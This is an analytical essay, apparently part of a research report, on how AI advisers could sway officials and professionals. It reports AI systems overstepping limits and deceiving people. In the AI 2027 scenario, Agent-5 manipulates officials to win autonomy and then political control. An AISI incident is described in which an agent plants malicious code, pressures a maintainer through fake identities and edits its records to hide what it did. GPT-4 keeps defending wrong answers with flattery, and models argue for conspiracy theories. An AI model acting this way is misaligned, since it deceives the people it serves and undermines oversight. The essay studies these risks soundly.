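*AI 2027* is the most detailed account of how an AI adviser might gain political power. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it as a scenario in April 2025, and they say much of it is guesswork. The adviser, Agent-5, belongs to a fictional American company, OpenBrain. A committee of company and government representatives oversees OpenBrain's work.

The story has two endings, depending on how this committee votes on whether to keep using an earlier AI that some researchers distrust. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other 6–4 to slow down, so two people changing their votes would reverse the result. The people arguing to continue are human executives and researchers, and their main argument is that a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

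In the ending where the committee continues, Agent-5 arrives soon after and wants more autonomy. It has read the company's internal messages, so it knows which arguments and evidence will appeal to the committee. Its copies quickly produce prototypes showing what it could do with more autonomy, such as running power plants better, developing profitable products and helping the military. The committee is delighted and grants the request. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that persuading the members isn't very hard, because they had decided months earlier that things were probably fine, and nothing bad had happened since.

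The AI then becomes an adviser to the government. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get access, and nearly all of them talk to it for hours every day. It explains complicated issues better than their staff can and finds better ways to reach their goals. Rivals who use it outcompete the few people who refuse. The rest come to depend on it both as a work tool and as a close friend, so losing access would be hard for them.

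Agent-5 uses this position in ordinary political ways, such as slightly adjusting its advice and trading favours by telling one senator what another wants when the two might make a deal. By the middle of 2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always follow its recommendations. It also persuades American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons and that they need its help to respond, while a Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. In this ending the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone.

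The scenario is evidence only that such a story can be coherent. Its most convincing feature is that the AI has little to argue against, because the officials already want to beat China and the AI offers them a way to do it. This also makes the scenario a weak test of whether persuasive skill matters, since an honest and equally capable AI might have won the same autonomy.

### Objections

Human advisers are often biased too. Military experts may exaggerate threats, economists have political leanings, and politicians sometimes trust experts too much or too little. Democracies have mostly coped with these problems. An AI adviser might be one more biased expert, and its developers will probably pay close attention to what it says on the most important questions.

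Human experts can also give slanted advice, but their biases may partly cancel out, and each expert reaches only a few decision-makers. A single AI could give the same slanted advice to every ministry at once. Leaders have also usually judged experts' motives themselves, and they might hand that judgment over to the AI too. But an AI is easier to check than a person in one respect, because an auditor can ask it the same question a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and look for a pattern in its answers.

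A sceptic can also argue that what looks like political talent is mostly luck. Famous leaders usually rose to power once, in circumstances that suited them, and few have done it again in a different country or era. Good salespeople seem to succeed largely by finding the right customers and making many attempts. A much better chess player wins almost every time, but chess has fixed rules and clear results. Politics is noisier, and people resist when they notice someone trying to manipulate them, so even enormous intelligence might bring only a small advantage.

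Political success probably does depend a lot on luck. Lyndon Johnson is the usual counterexample, because his biographers describe extraordinary skill at winning over colleagues, but one case can't show how much of political success is skill. A stronger objection is that those who can try many times are more likely to get lucky. An AI that advises thousands of officials could drop the approaches that fail and continue with those that work. It also doesn't need to win power as a politician does, because it can work for whoever has already won. Luck is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an AI could take over a country by charisma, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could steer one as an adviser people consult because it is useful.

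The strongest objection seems to be that leaders would defer to a competent AI, as a politician defers to a longtime adviser, rather than be persuaded by it. If so, teaching officials to resist clever arguments would do little good, and the task would be to build advisers that deserve the trust they get. Refusing to defer has a downside too, since a minister who ignores a better judge than herself will make worse decisions.

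Deference and persuasion can work together. An AI has to choose what to recommend and how to present it, but a trusted adviser needs to make only a modest case, so most of its influence comes from trust. The example of the prosecutor and the judge shows another kind of influence, which needs neither eloquence nor deference. The judge doesn't trust the prosecutor and weighs the evidence perfectly, yet she convicts twice as many people as she would after a perfect test.

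An AI adviser seems more likely to cause a catastrophe through a series of small decisions than through a single one. It might persuade leaders to delay an inspection, move a sceptical official to another job or give it access to one more system. Each step would look reasonable by itself, and human advisers recommend such things all the time. There may be no single catastrophic decision that an AI could talk leaders into and human advisers could not.

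### Who gains from the influence

A persuasive AI adviser could serve the person using it, the company that built it, or itself. People often confuse these cases, which call for different remedies.

A user gains power if an AI helps them persuade others. In their paper on AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could go to those who can best afford the strongest systems, such as large companies, political campaigns and states. These groups already spend heavily on influencing the public, and more effective persuasion could widen their lead. Wider access to the strongest systems would reduce this problem.

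But even equal access wouldn't stop the suppliers from gaining power. If both sides in a dispute rely on the same few AI companies, those companies gain leverage over both. An owner can also change what a chatbot says. According to House Judiciary Democrats, Musk had Grok altered to make it less "politically correct", and in July 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Adolf Hitler. That change was obvious, and presumably nobody intended the result, but a slight bias in advice about tariffs would be much harder to spot.

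The letter also mentions Musk's large business interests in China, an ally of Maduro. If anything, leaving Maduro in power would have helped those interests, so Grok's reported answer is not evidence that it was serving its owner. One answer is rarely enough to show whose interests an adviser serves. Investigators would need to compare many answers, for example from before and after the company changed the model, or answers to questions where the company has money at stake with answers to similar questions where it does not.

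The AI itself gains only if it has aims of its own, as Agent-5 does. In that case, the company's control over the model would offer no protection, because the AI would be steering the company too.

Concentrated influence doesn't necessarily lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from it has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Spreading powerful AI more widely is also risky, since it may be harder to monitor. Hackenburg and colleagues add that much existing political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so AI influence should be compared with that advocacy rather than with an ideal of neutral advice.

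### Competing advisers

A leader could consult several AIs from different companies. The courtroom example shows why this might help. Suppose the defence can also order a test, and picks one that confirms guilt in one in ten guilty people and in no innocent people. Of the 60 defendants the judge was about to convict, this test confirms the guilt of 3. Of the other 57 defendants, 27 are guilty, or about 47%, which is just below the level at which she convicts, so she acquits them all. The prosecutor gets 3 convictions instead of 60. A prosecutor who expects this would do better to order a perfect test and get 30 convictions.

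Competition between persuaders led to more disclosure in some settings and less in others, according to research reviewed in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020). The paper's own model considers rival lobbyists who commission reports to sway a politician's vote on a climate bill. In that model, there is always an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, in which all the lobbyists reveal everything.

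*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines when several AIs with different biases can serve a person as well as one AI that fully shares her goals. The main condition, called market alignment, is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to hers. The paper gives the example of a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI cares about the patient but also prefers its sponsor's drug.

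Competition between AI advisers removes their opposing biases but not the ones they share. Suppose two such AIs each add 0.3 to the value of their own sponsor's drug. Averaging their estimates adds 0.15 to each drug, so the average ranks the two drugs as the doctor would. But it also overrates both drugs relative to no drug, so it could favor a drug when doing nothing is best.

Collina and colleagues prove that when the condition holds and an ideal adviser could have shown the user her best choice, she does as well in every equilibrium with the biased AIs as she would have with that adviser. They also prove, with fewer assumptions, that a user who tests all the AIs and then relies on the best one does nearly as well as with an ideal adviser. Both results assume that each company fixes its AI's behaviour in advance, as happens when it releases a particular version of a model.

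The paper's experiments tested whether a mixture of imperfect AIs can realistically represent a person's values. In one, a language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios using a prompt that stood in for a person's values. It also judged them using up to 100 reworded versions of that prompt, which stood in for imperfect AIs. The best weighted combination of the reworded versions matched the original's judgments much better than any single version did. Experiments with movie ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls gave the same result. This suggests that a mixture of AIs can represent someone's values fairly well, but the experiments did not involve leaders listening to rival advisers.

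Shared biases among AI advisers could be the main difficulty for governments. AI companies compete, but they may all prefer light regulation and larger government contracts. A minister who asked models from four of them about a new AI law might hear the same slant each time and mistake it for agreement among independent experts. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs have different goals but make a deal with each other at the humans' expense.

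Leaders would also have to want the disagreement. The result about testing several AIs assumes that the user picks the one that serves her best. If a president instead picked the one that agreed with him most often, every company would have a reason to build an AI that flatters him, and competition would worsen the problem Yarhi-Milo describes.

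## What happens when professionals rely on AI advice

Most participants in AI persuasion experiments are survey volunteers, who may be easier or harder to sway than a minister or a company director. Management consultants are a closer match, because clients pay them for their judgement. In experiments with consultants, AI advice improved their work on some tasks but led many of them to the wrong answer on another.

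### Three effects of advice

Advice can improve a decision, make someone more confident in it, or simply move them towards the adviser's view. These effects can easily come apart. Suppose a manager expects sales to grow by 4% next year and is fairly sure that the figure will be between 1% and 7%. An AI forecasts 10%. She raises her own forecast to 7% and narrows her range to between 6% and 8%. One common measure of her movement is the share of the distance to the advice that she covered:

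weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (advice − first forecast) = (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4) = 0.5

She has moved halfway to the AI's view and become more confident. If sales grow by 5%, the advice has doubled her error from 1 point to 2, and the true figure is outside her new range, though it was inside the old one. If sales grow by 9%, the same shift has cut her error from 5 points to 2. A study can therefore show whether advice helped only if it compares the decisions with a right answer.

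AI forecasts could easily cause this kind of overconfidence. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models predicted that recent trends in stock returns would continue, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. The forecasts were too optimistic, and the ranges around them were too narrow. The researchers tested the models without investors, but an investor who adopted the forecasts would take on both faults.

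### Consultants with and without GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus some training in how to use it. The consultants had a reason to try hard because their results could affect their bonuses.

About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, all about developing and selling a new shoe. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The average score was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with AI, and 5.9 with both AI and training. Consultants with AI also completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. The weaker half of the consultants improved more than the stronger half, though both improved.

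The other half had to recommend which of a fictional company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything a consultant would need, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
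| Average time, in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the recommendation, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The AI reduced the share of right answers by 14 percentage points without training (95% confidence interval 3 to 24) and by about 25 points with it (95% confidence interval 14 to 35). The harm is fairly certain, but the intervals are too wide to pin down its size.

These figures also give a minimum for how many consultants the AI misled. About 84.5% would have found the right answer on their own. Among consultants without training, the AI led at least 14% to a wrong answer, or about one in six of those who would have been right. Among those with training, it misled at least 25%, or nearly three in ten. The true shares are higher if the AI also helped some people who would otherwise have been wrong. Still, most of the consultants who used GPT-4 got the right answer, so they did not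 simply obey it.

The trained group did worst, which is odd because training had slightly improved results on the shoe tasks. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. If it was real, the training may have made consultants more willing to hand the work to the AI, which would fit with the trained group spending the least time on the task.

The coherence scores came from other BCG consultants and from business students, who judged how clear and persuasive each recommendation was without knowing the right answer. AI raised these scores even for wrong recommendations, which averaged 5.3 without AI and about 7 with it. That is higher than the 6.0 average for right recommendations written without AI. The comparison is slightly unfair, because some consultants misled by the AI were probably stronger than those who went wrong on their own, and may have written better anyway.

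This could matter more to a chief executive than the drop in accuracy. She often can't redo the analysis behind a recommendation, so she judges it partly by how well its author argues. That works if careful analysts tend to write the clearest reports, but AI makes careless analysis read just as well.

GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers chose a single task to make it fail. A current model would probably solve that task, so the loss of 14 to 25 points is a poor guide to how often AI misleads consultants now. The broader problem is that two tasks may look equally hard to a person when one is easy for an AI and the other is very difficult. As models improve, they should fail less often, but professionals may also get worse at expecting the failures.

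The experiment measured whether decisions were better. Some consultants ended up with GPT-4's wrong answer, but this doesn't show GPT-4 persuaded them, because some may have copied the answer to save time without first forming an opinion of their own.

### Consultants who questioned the answer

Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a second study of 72 BCG consultants who did have doubts about GPT-4's output and tried to check it. In a very similar task, they had to choose one of a fictional company's clothing brands for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

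When consultants first questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it added statistics and other supporting information. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to work harder and more openly, but kept the same conclusion. After more questions, it combined claims about its own credibility with more calculations and friendly references to what "we" were doing. One reply apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data.

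*Validating LLM Output?*, MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of the researchers' own article, warns that the volume of unrequested data could lead professionals to override their expert judgement. The fact-filled messages that beat champion debaters worked in a similar way, although those models were told to persuade and GPT-4 was not here.

Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, thinks people in this position are persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. That may well happen, but Walsh doesn't say how many of the 72 consultants accepted it. The study also had no comparison group whose AI readily admitted mistakes. It is therefore evidence of how GPT-4 replied to doubts, but only weak evidence of how those replies affected the consultants.

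It is also unclear whether the replies were a strategy. When someone asks a language model to justify an answer, it writes a justification. If it has missed the crucial detail in an interview, each new justification will start from the same mistake and give more reasons for the wrong brand. The consultant may find these reasons just as convincing even if nothing in the model was aiming to convince.

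Whatever the cause, questioning an AI is a poor way to check it if it defends its wrong answers as readily as its right ones. Suppose it stands by 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A consultant who is 70% sure that a recommendation is right asks about it, and the AI stands by it. She should now be about 71% sure:

(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 0.71

If three pages of new figures leave her feeling 90% sure, she has become much more confident while learning almost nothing. She would learn far more by rereading the interviews, because their content doesn't depend on the AI.

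Hila Lifshitz, another of the researchers, concludes that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture", the common practice of relying on a person to approve an AI's work, "is compromised". This seems too strong, given that 60% to 71% of the consultants in the larger experiment got the right answer with an AI that tended to be wrong. A better test would randomly assign consultants to check a recommendation either by questioning the AI or by going back to the documents, then compare how many in each group found the mistake.

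### A football match that never took place

Officials have also made decisions based partly on material invented by AI. A safety group at Birmingham City Council banned supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's November 2025 match against Aston Villa in the city. The group acted on the advice of West Midlands Police, whose intelligence included a reference to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and the London club West Ham. That match never took place, and the reference to it was invented by AI.

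The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the fictitious match "arose as a result of a use of Microsoft Copilot", an AI assistant, according to the Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). He had previously told them that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. The force suspended its use of Copilot and an official review followed, according to the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026).

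Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* shows that the false claim was only part of the case for the ban, so the group might have banned the supporters without it.

This was a failure to check, with no sign of skilled persuasion. In the published accounts, Copilot did not argue for a ban or overcome anybody's doubts. It produced a false statement, and people passed it on. A newspaper's mistake could have had the same effect. Checking a list of the club's past matches would have exposed the error within minutes. The case would be evidence of persuasion if Copilot had convinced an officer who doubted that the match took place.

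The false claim also became more credible as it moved between organisations. The safety group took it for police intelligence, much as military officials had taken a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo for an analyst's work. Nobody had checked the claim at the start, though the group's members may have had good reason to trust the police. When MPs asked where the claim came from, even the chief constable gave them the wrong answer.

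Cases like this are a biased sample of AI's influence on officials. This one came to light because anyone could check that the match had never happened. If Copilot had described only real matches but emphasized the violent ones, the police might have given the same advice, with no false statement to find. We can conclude from the known cases that officials sometimes trust AI without checking it, but not how often it affects their decisions.

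### The software maintainer

Unlike Copilot and GPT-4, which did not need their users to reach a particular decision, another AI needed one from a stranger in July 2026 and tried to get it through deception.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code.

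When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI (2026) concluded in October that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. Its behaviour looks like strategic deception rather than habit, because it changed its story when people became suspicious. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The fake accounts also made it look as if several people had independently agreed. A minister might get the same false impression by accident if all her sources had consulted the same AI.

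The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. The other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 19 actions were of several kinds, including attempts to plant instructions for other AI systems, so nine in 43 is not the rate at which Mythos 5 tried to manipulate people.

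The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules, but the agent also broke the limits in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in a simulated setting to test one possible excuse for the agent, that it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. A sincere belief that nobody was real doesn't seem to explain all of the attacks. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

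The incident shows that an AI may try to manipulate someone without being told to. It is much weaker evidence of how good the AI is at manipulation. The attempt failed, but even a method that works nine times in ten can fail on its first try. AISI thought that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

The maintainer was also in a strong position to resist. Maintainers of public software can expect bad code from strangers, and they lose very little by rejecting one change. A careful maintainer can therefore demand strong evidence before accepting a change, which makes them hard to steer. The safety group in Birmingham was in nearly the opposite position, because believing a warning about violence may have seemed the cautious choice.

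### Ministers and boards

None of this evidence comes from ministers or company boards making real, high-stakes decisions. The consultants advised fictional companies, and the larger experiment's brand task took them well under an hour. A minister may think about a decision for weeks, hear from officials who disagree and have to defend the result in public, which should make her harder to mislead. But she may also know less about the subject than a consultant knows about brands, and have used the same AI every day for a year, which could make her easier to mislead.

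This kind of experiment would be hard to run on a cabinet. Researchers would need about 140 decisions with AI and 140 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in right answers from 84% to 70%. A cabinet doesn't make 280 comparable decisions in a year, and few of its decisions have a right answer that everyone accepts. It would also be hard to justify giving ministers deliberately slanted advice, as researchers did with volunteers in the basic income experiment, when the decisions affect millions.

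A government could still measure an AI's influence on officials by randomly choosing which policy papers include the AI's recommendation. Officials would record their view, and how sure they were of it, before and after reading each paper. This would show how far the AI changed their views and whether it made them more confident. The government might have to wait years to find out whether their decisions were any better, and for many decisions it would never know.

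## How well people and AI recognise each other's lies

Officials and consultants would be much harder to mislead if they could tell when an adviser was lying, but people are surprisingly bad at this, even face to face. AI systems range from equally bad to moderately better at detecting people's lies. People who talk to an AI seem to barely notice its false claims.

### Why people are poor lie detectors

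*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges met or watched each speaker only briefly, without a polygraph, training or other help. Usually half of the statements were lies, so guessing would have scored 50%. On average, the judges got 54% right, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

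Hardly anyone is much better than others at detecting lies. The best individual score in these studies was about 75%, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*, and with so many participants, luck alone could have produced a score that high. Aamodt and Custer pooled 108 studies in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006) and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. People who were confident in their judgments were no more accurate than those who were hesitant.

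*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, found that people miss lies mainly because liars behave so much like honest people, rather than because observers look for the wrong signs, such as a shifty gaze. People say they watch a speaker's eyes, but in practice they tend to suspect speakers who seem incompetent or unsure. Those impressions are close to the best guide that behaviour offers, though still a poor one. Teaching people better signs would therefore help much less than finding ways to make liars behave less like honest people.

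Bond and DePaulo suggest that the signs of lying are so weak because most lies are small and the people who tell them feel little guilt. These liars have no anxiety to show, although people imagine liars as tormented and anxious. Honest people with a lot at stake often do show anxiety, and Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who were keen to be believed looked more deceptive. An innocent murder suspect may therefore look more deceptive than someone lying about why they missed a party.

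The tendency to believe others has a different cause. The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe what they hear by default and don't consider that it might be a lie until something makes them suspicious. He once considered this lazy thinking, but now thinks it is useful. Most people are honest most of the time, and nobody could hold a conversation while checking every sentence. But it also means that a liar who gives no obvious reason for suspicion will usually succeed.

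### Language models as judges of people

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) found that language models were almost exactly as accurate as the average person at telling true statements from false ones, even though AI doesn't get tired and has read most of the research on lying. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony and interviews about cheating. In half of the runs, the model could consult research on one of seven theories of deception. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.5% of the time with the research and 54.6% without it.

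The choice of theory strongly affected how often the models judged statements to be true. One theory, the verifiability approach, holds that honest people give details that others could check, while liars avoid them. After reading research on this theory, the models judged only 32% of statements to be true, compared with 88% after reading research on Levine's own theory of default belief. An employer could therefore make the same applicants look mostly dishonest or mostly honest by changing what the AI reads first.

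Other tests also show biases that shift with the setting. In earlier work that Markowitz and Levine review, one Gemini model tended to believe people who talked about their friends but disbelieve people interrogated about cheating. Telling it to act as an FBI agent rather than a student made no meaningful difference. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were less trusting than other models but still more trusting than people.

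*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that larger language models were not notably more accurate at detecting lies. The paper suggests that models may mainly judge whether a statement is plausible. If so, a better-informed model would catch more lies about public facts, but it could not tell whether a stranger really likes her flatmate.

### Programs trained to detect lies

Programs trained on examples of lies and truths do better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled the results of 3,653 such programs from 25 years of research on written and transcribed statements. The programs' average accuracy was 74.4% (confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) when half of the statements were lies. Language models specially trained for the task were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than older statistical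 methods, while general-purpose chatbots were about 1 point less accurate.

Human analysts who score statements by hand with checklists reach about 70% accuracy. Because such different methods give nearly the same result, Loconte and colleagues suspect that 70–75% is a ceiling for this kind of research. The statements themselves may not contain enough information to separate lies from truths. But the limit could also come from poor data, in which case better data might raise it.

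The data are probably poor. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth researchers could check. A quarter used hotel reviews, with real ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid online workers. A program could score well on these by learning how TripAdvisor users write, without learning anything about lying. Markowitz and Levine mention a test in which language models scored nearly 80% on courtroom testimony. Researchers often infer who lied in such data from the court's decision, so the models may have been predicting verdicts.

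The programs are also less accurate on unfamiliar material. Researchers tested only 24% of them on a separate set of statements, where accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower on average. In some studies, accuracy fell to chance level when the subject changed, for instance from lies about opinions to lies about intentions.

Video might add information that text lacks. Suen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, trained a neural network on the facial expressions and head movements of 121 people applying to one Taiwanese company. Its scores explained 84% of the variation in how much applicants later admitted, in a questionnaire, to deceiving the interviewer, and matched these admissions better than the ratings of 30 experienced recruiters did. But because the researchers relied on the admissions, anyone who lied in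 the interview and then denied it in the questionnaire counted as honest. The network may therefore have learned to recognise people who are willing to confess.

Suen and colleagues also describe iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded system in which an animated border guard questioned travellers and scored their truthfulness. In a test with only 32 volunteers, it correctly classified about 76% of honest people and 74% of deceptive ones. Because the volunteers didn't risk being turned away at a border, their results give little idea of how nervous but honest travellers would score.

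### How people use a detector's verdict

Even a good detector might not help much if people use it badly. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge statements after seeing the verdict of an invented AI detector. Its accuracy was 54% for some participants and 89% for others. People followed the more accurate detector more closely, but they departed further from its more confident verdicts, especially accusations of lying. Their judgments were no more accurate than the detector's verdicts, and sometimes less accurate. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, a program was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule it.

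People seem reluctant to call a stranger a liar, and they overestimate their own skill at spotting lies. But in an experiment described in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), the minority who chose to consult a lie detector with 67% accuracy almost always accepted its verdict.

The difference may come from who asks for a verdict. People who choose to run a detector probably already trust it or suspect the speaker. Outside the laboratory, managers and police officers would usually be the ones making that choice. They might use a mediocre detector mainly on people they already distrust, and then believe it when its result matches their suspicion.

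### What a reliable detector would change

A lie detector has to be fairly good before it helps at all against someone who adapts to it. Suppose a broker sells 100 companies, of which 30 are sound and 70 are faulty. Buyers can't see the faults, but they know these numbers and how often the broker lies. They buy whenever a company is at least 50% likely to be sound. As with the prosecutor and the judge, the broker does best by praising the 30 sound companies and falsely praising 30 of the faulty ones. The buyers then buy all 60.

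Now give the buyers a detector that catches half of all lies and never accuses an honest seller. The broker can respond by lying about 60 faulty companies instead of 30:

successful lies = lies told × (1 − share caught) = 60 × 0.5 = 30

The buyers still buy 30 faulty companies, so the detector hasn't helped them. They start to benefit only when it catches more than four lies in seven (57%), because the broker then runs out of faulty companies to lie about. If it caught 80%, the broker could lie about all 70 and only 14 lies would succeed. The example assumes that a broker caught lying loses only that sale. If they also lost their licence, a much weaker detector could keep them honest.

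An accurate lie detector would mainly benefit whoever decided whom to test and what to ask. An employer could test whether applicants had invented their experience, but applicants probably couldn't test the employer about planned redundancies. The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* imagines random tests of government officials for illegal influence, which people could avoid by staying out of government. A dictator could use the same machine to ask every general whether he was plotting a coup. If disloyalty is rare, such tests would also flag many loyal people, a problem shared by lie detectors used on AI.

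Some honest people would gain too. A country that had given up a weapons programme could let its officials take the test instead of opening every military base to inspectors. The test only checks sincerity, though, so it can't catch an official whose own government has misled them. Someone selling a sound company could prove it was sound and ask for a better price.

Nobody has shown that any detector is reliable enough for these uses. An accuracy of 74% means about one wrong verdict in four, and that figure comes mostly from tests on fake reviews and invented stories. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed covered complete fabrications, whereas real liars more often add a false detail to a true account. Diplomats and executives would also have lawyers, time to rehearse and a strong reason to learn what the detector looks for.

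An unreliable detector could still deter some lies if people believed it worked. In an experiment described in *Why Don’t People Lie More*, students recorded one true and one false video about a news event. They expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but viewers who were paid to guess correctly did little better than chance. A machine that doesn't work might frighten people into honesty if they already overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. It would lose this effect once a few liars had beaten it and told others.

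### False claims that listeners don't notice

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners' sense of being lied to was barely related to the share of a persuader's claims that were false. The correlation was only 0.05, so the share of false claims explained about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion.

Listeners' opinions also changed about as much with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This matters more than the suspicion ratings because listeners could have discounted doubtful claims without calling anyone a liar, but there is little sign that they did.

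These results cover human persuaders as well as AI, so they don't show that people are worse at noticing an AI's falsehoods than a person's. But an AI makes far more claims per conversation, so more of its falsehoods go unnoticed even if people detect the same share from each. Training an AI to be more persuasive can also make it less accurate, and listeners would be unlikely to notice.

A listener who spotted a wrong figure could also have thought it was an honest mistake. An experiment gives a clearer result when the persuader knows the right answer and sometimes argues against it.

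### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment like this with their quiz. Each of the ten questions had two answers, and the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. They knew that the persuader's input "may or may not be helpful", and they weren't allowed to search the web.

| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
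|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Two experiments compared human persuaders with AI models that are now old. In the first, Claude improved people's accuracy more than the humans did when it argued for the truth, and reduced it about twice as much as they did when it argued against the truth. In the second, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% when it argued for the truth and lowered it to 57.8% when it didn't. It misled people more effectively than the humans did but was not clearly better at informing them.

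A dishonest Claude seems to have hurt accuracy more than an honest Claude helped it, but there were also more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. People working alone got about 70% of answers right and 30% wrong. An honest Claude corrected roughly two in five of the wrong answers, while a dishonest Claude spoiled roughly one in five of the right ones. People therefore resisted false arguments to some extent, most likely because they already knew many of the answers.

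People couldn't separate good advice from bad well enough to benefit from it. Averaged over honest and dishonest advice, people with Claude got 68.8% right and people with a human persuader got 70.2%, the same as people who had no advice. Someone who recognised and ignored the dishonest half of Claude's advice could have kept the benefit of the honest half and scored about 76%.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

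Most people care little about trivia answers, so false beliefs about the world are a better test. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that a conversation with GPT-4 could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories, including those about faked moon landings and vaccine plots. The result was encouraging because many people had thought evidence could hardly change such beliefs. The study did not establish whether the AI succeeded because it was right or simply because it argued well.

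In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which a total of 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued either for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories just as readily and had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o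 supplied invented evidence.

In these two experiments, people rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and did not think the AI arguing for them was more biased. They also trusted AI slightly more afterwards. People may have given these ratings partly because they like to hear that their suspicions are right. Across all four experiments, people rated the AI that argued against conspiracies slightly higher, so they don't seem to generally prefer the misleading one. But the ratings give no evidence that people could tell which AI was misleading them.

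True arguments had one advantage over false ones, in that they more often changed people's beliefs by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. False arguments more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while true arguments more often led them to give it up.

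### Misleading people with true facts

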